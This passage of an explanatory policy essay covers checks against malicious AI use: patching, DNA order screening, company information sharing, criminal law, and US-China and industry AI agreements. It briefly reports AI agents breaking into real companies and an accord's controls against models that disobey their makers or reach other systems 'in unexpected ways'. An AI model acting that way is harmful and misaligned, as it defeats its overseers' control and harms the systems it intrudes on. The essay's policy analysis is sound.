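Patches protect a computer regardless of who attacks it or which model they use, so they are more useful against altered models than any control on chips or weights. The June order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which companies and the government coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first. In April, Anthropic had similarly given selected partners early access to its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their defences before others had it.

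Hospitals had 59 days to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry, and many did not. AI can now turn a published patch into a working attack before users receive the update, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Finding flaws faster will help only if the owners of old machines can also install patches faster.

Biology has nothing like a software patch that takes effect overnight. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the closest thing biology has to a check that works whatever AI model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known pathogens and refuse dangerous ones. An attacker with a model that answers every question would still have to get past this screening, at least until he could make the DNA himself.

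AI companies can warn one another about attackers too. When Anthropic banned the Yemen cell, it passed information to governments and to other companies, which could then look for the same people among their own users. Sharing fingerprints of model files, as social media companies do with terrorist videos, would work less well, because any fine-tuning changes the file and therefore its fingerprint. Companies also can't report what someone does with a model on a private laptop, because they can't see it.

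Criminal law is the last of the internet's checks. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, mostly under existing hacking and fraud laws. These laws punish people for what they do with AI, whereas Yampolskiy wanted governments to criminalize building a malevolent system.

After a series of bombings by Irish nationalists, Britain passed the Explosive Substances Act of 1883. The Act banned making or possessing explosives in circumstances that suggested an unlawful purpose, so prosecutors did not have to wait for an explosion. In February 2025 the British government proposed a similar law for one kind of AI, which would make it illegal to create, possess or distribute tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse.

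That works because such a tool has no innocent use. A general-purpose model without safeguards has several innocent uses, so prosecutors would have to prove what its maker intended, perhaps from the maker's messages or training examples. Such a law could be used to prosecute people who sell altered models to criminals. It would not deter a suicidal attacker, and a government that orders surveillance software is unlikely to prosecute itself.

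### What governments have agreed by late 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while the Chinese statement refers to AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare how they test models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

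The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi Jinping said that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account explains how one side would check that the other was keeping its word. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened to retaliate over the chip rule.

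Requiring a person to take part in military decisions protects against a machine misreading a radar signal, but not against a commander who wants to use AI to kill civilians, because he is the person taking part.

The same is true of most of the promises American companies have made. At the end of September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the deadlines they accepted in December. By the end of 2026 each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and by the end of January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into other computer systems "in unexpected ways". They are a reasonable response to a year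 in which AI agents broke into real companies, but they address models that disobey their makers, and a malicious builder's model may be doing what he wants.

There are also doubts about whether those checking the companies would be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, have been told to report informally to a White House office.

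Rules elsewhere cover some deliberate harm. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses, such as building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, but it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments, both limited to non-military AI. A government that wants AI for war or for watching its opponents can usually claim one of these exceptions.

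The US-China channel could still be useful after a deliberate attack. If terrorists used AI to shut down a power grid, each government might suspect the other, and a quick message could prevent retaliation against the wrong country. Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists would require a more specific agreement, such as the proposed ban on publishing models with an expert virologist's skills. Both governments have reason to want one, as the Americans and Soviets did when they wrote the NPT. But China would have to give up more, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed.
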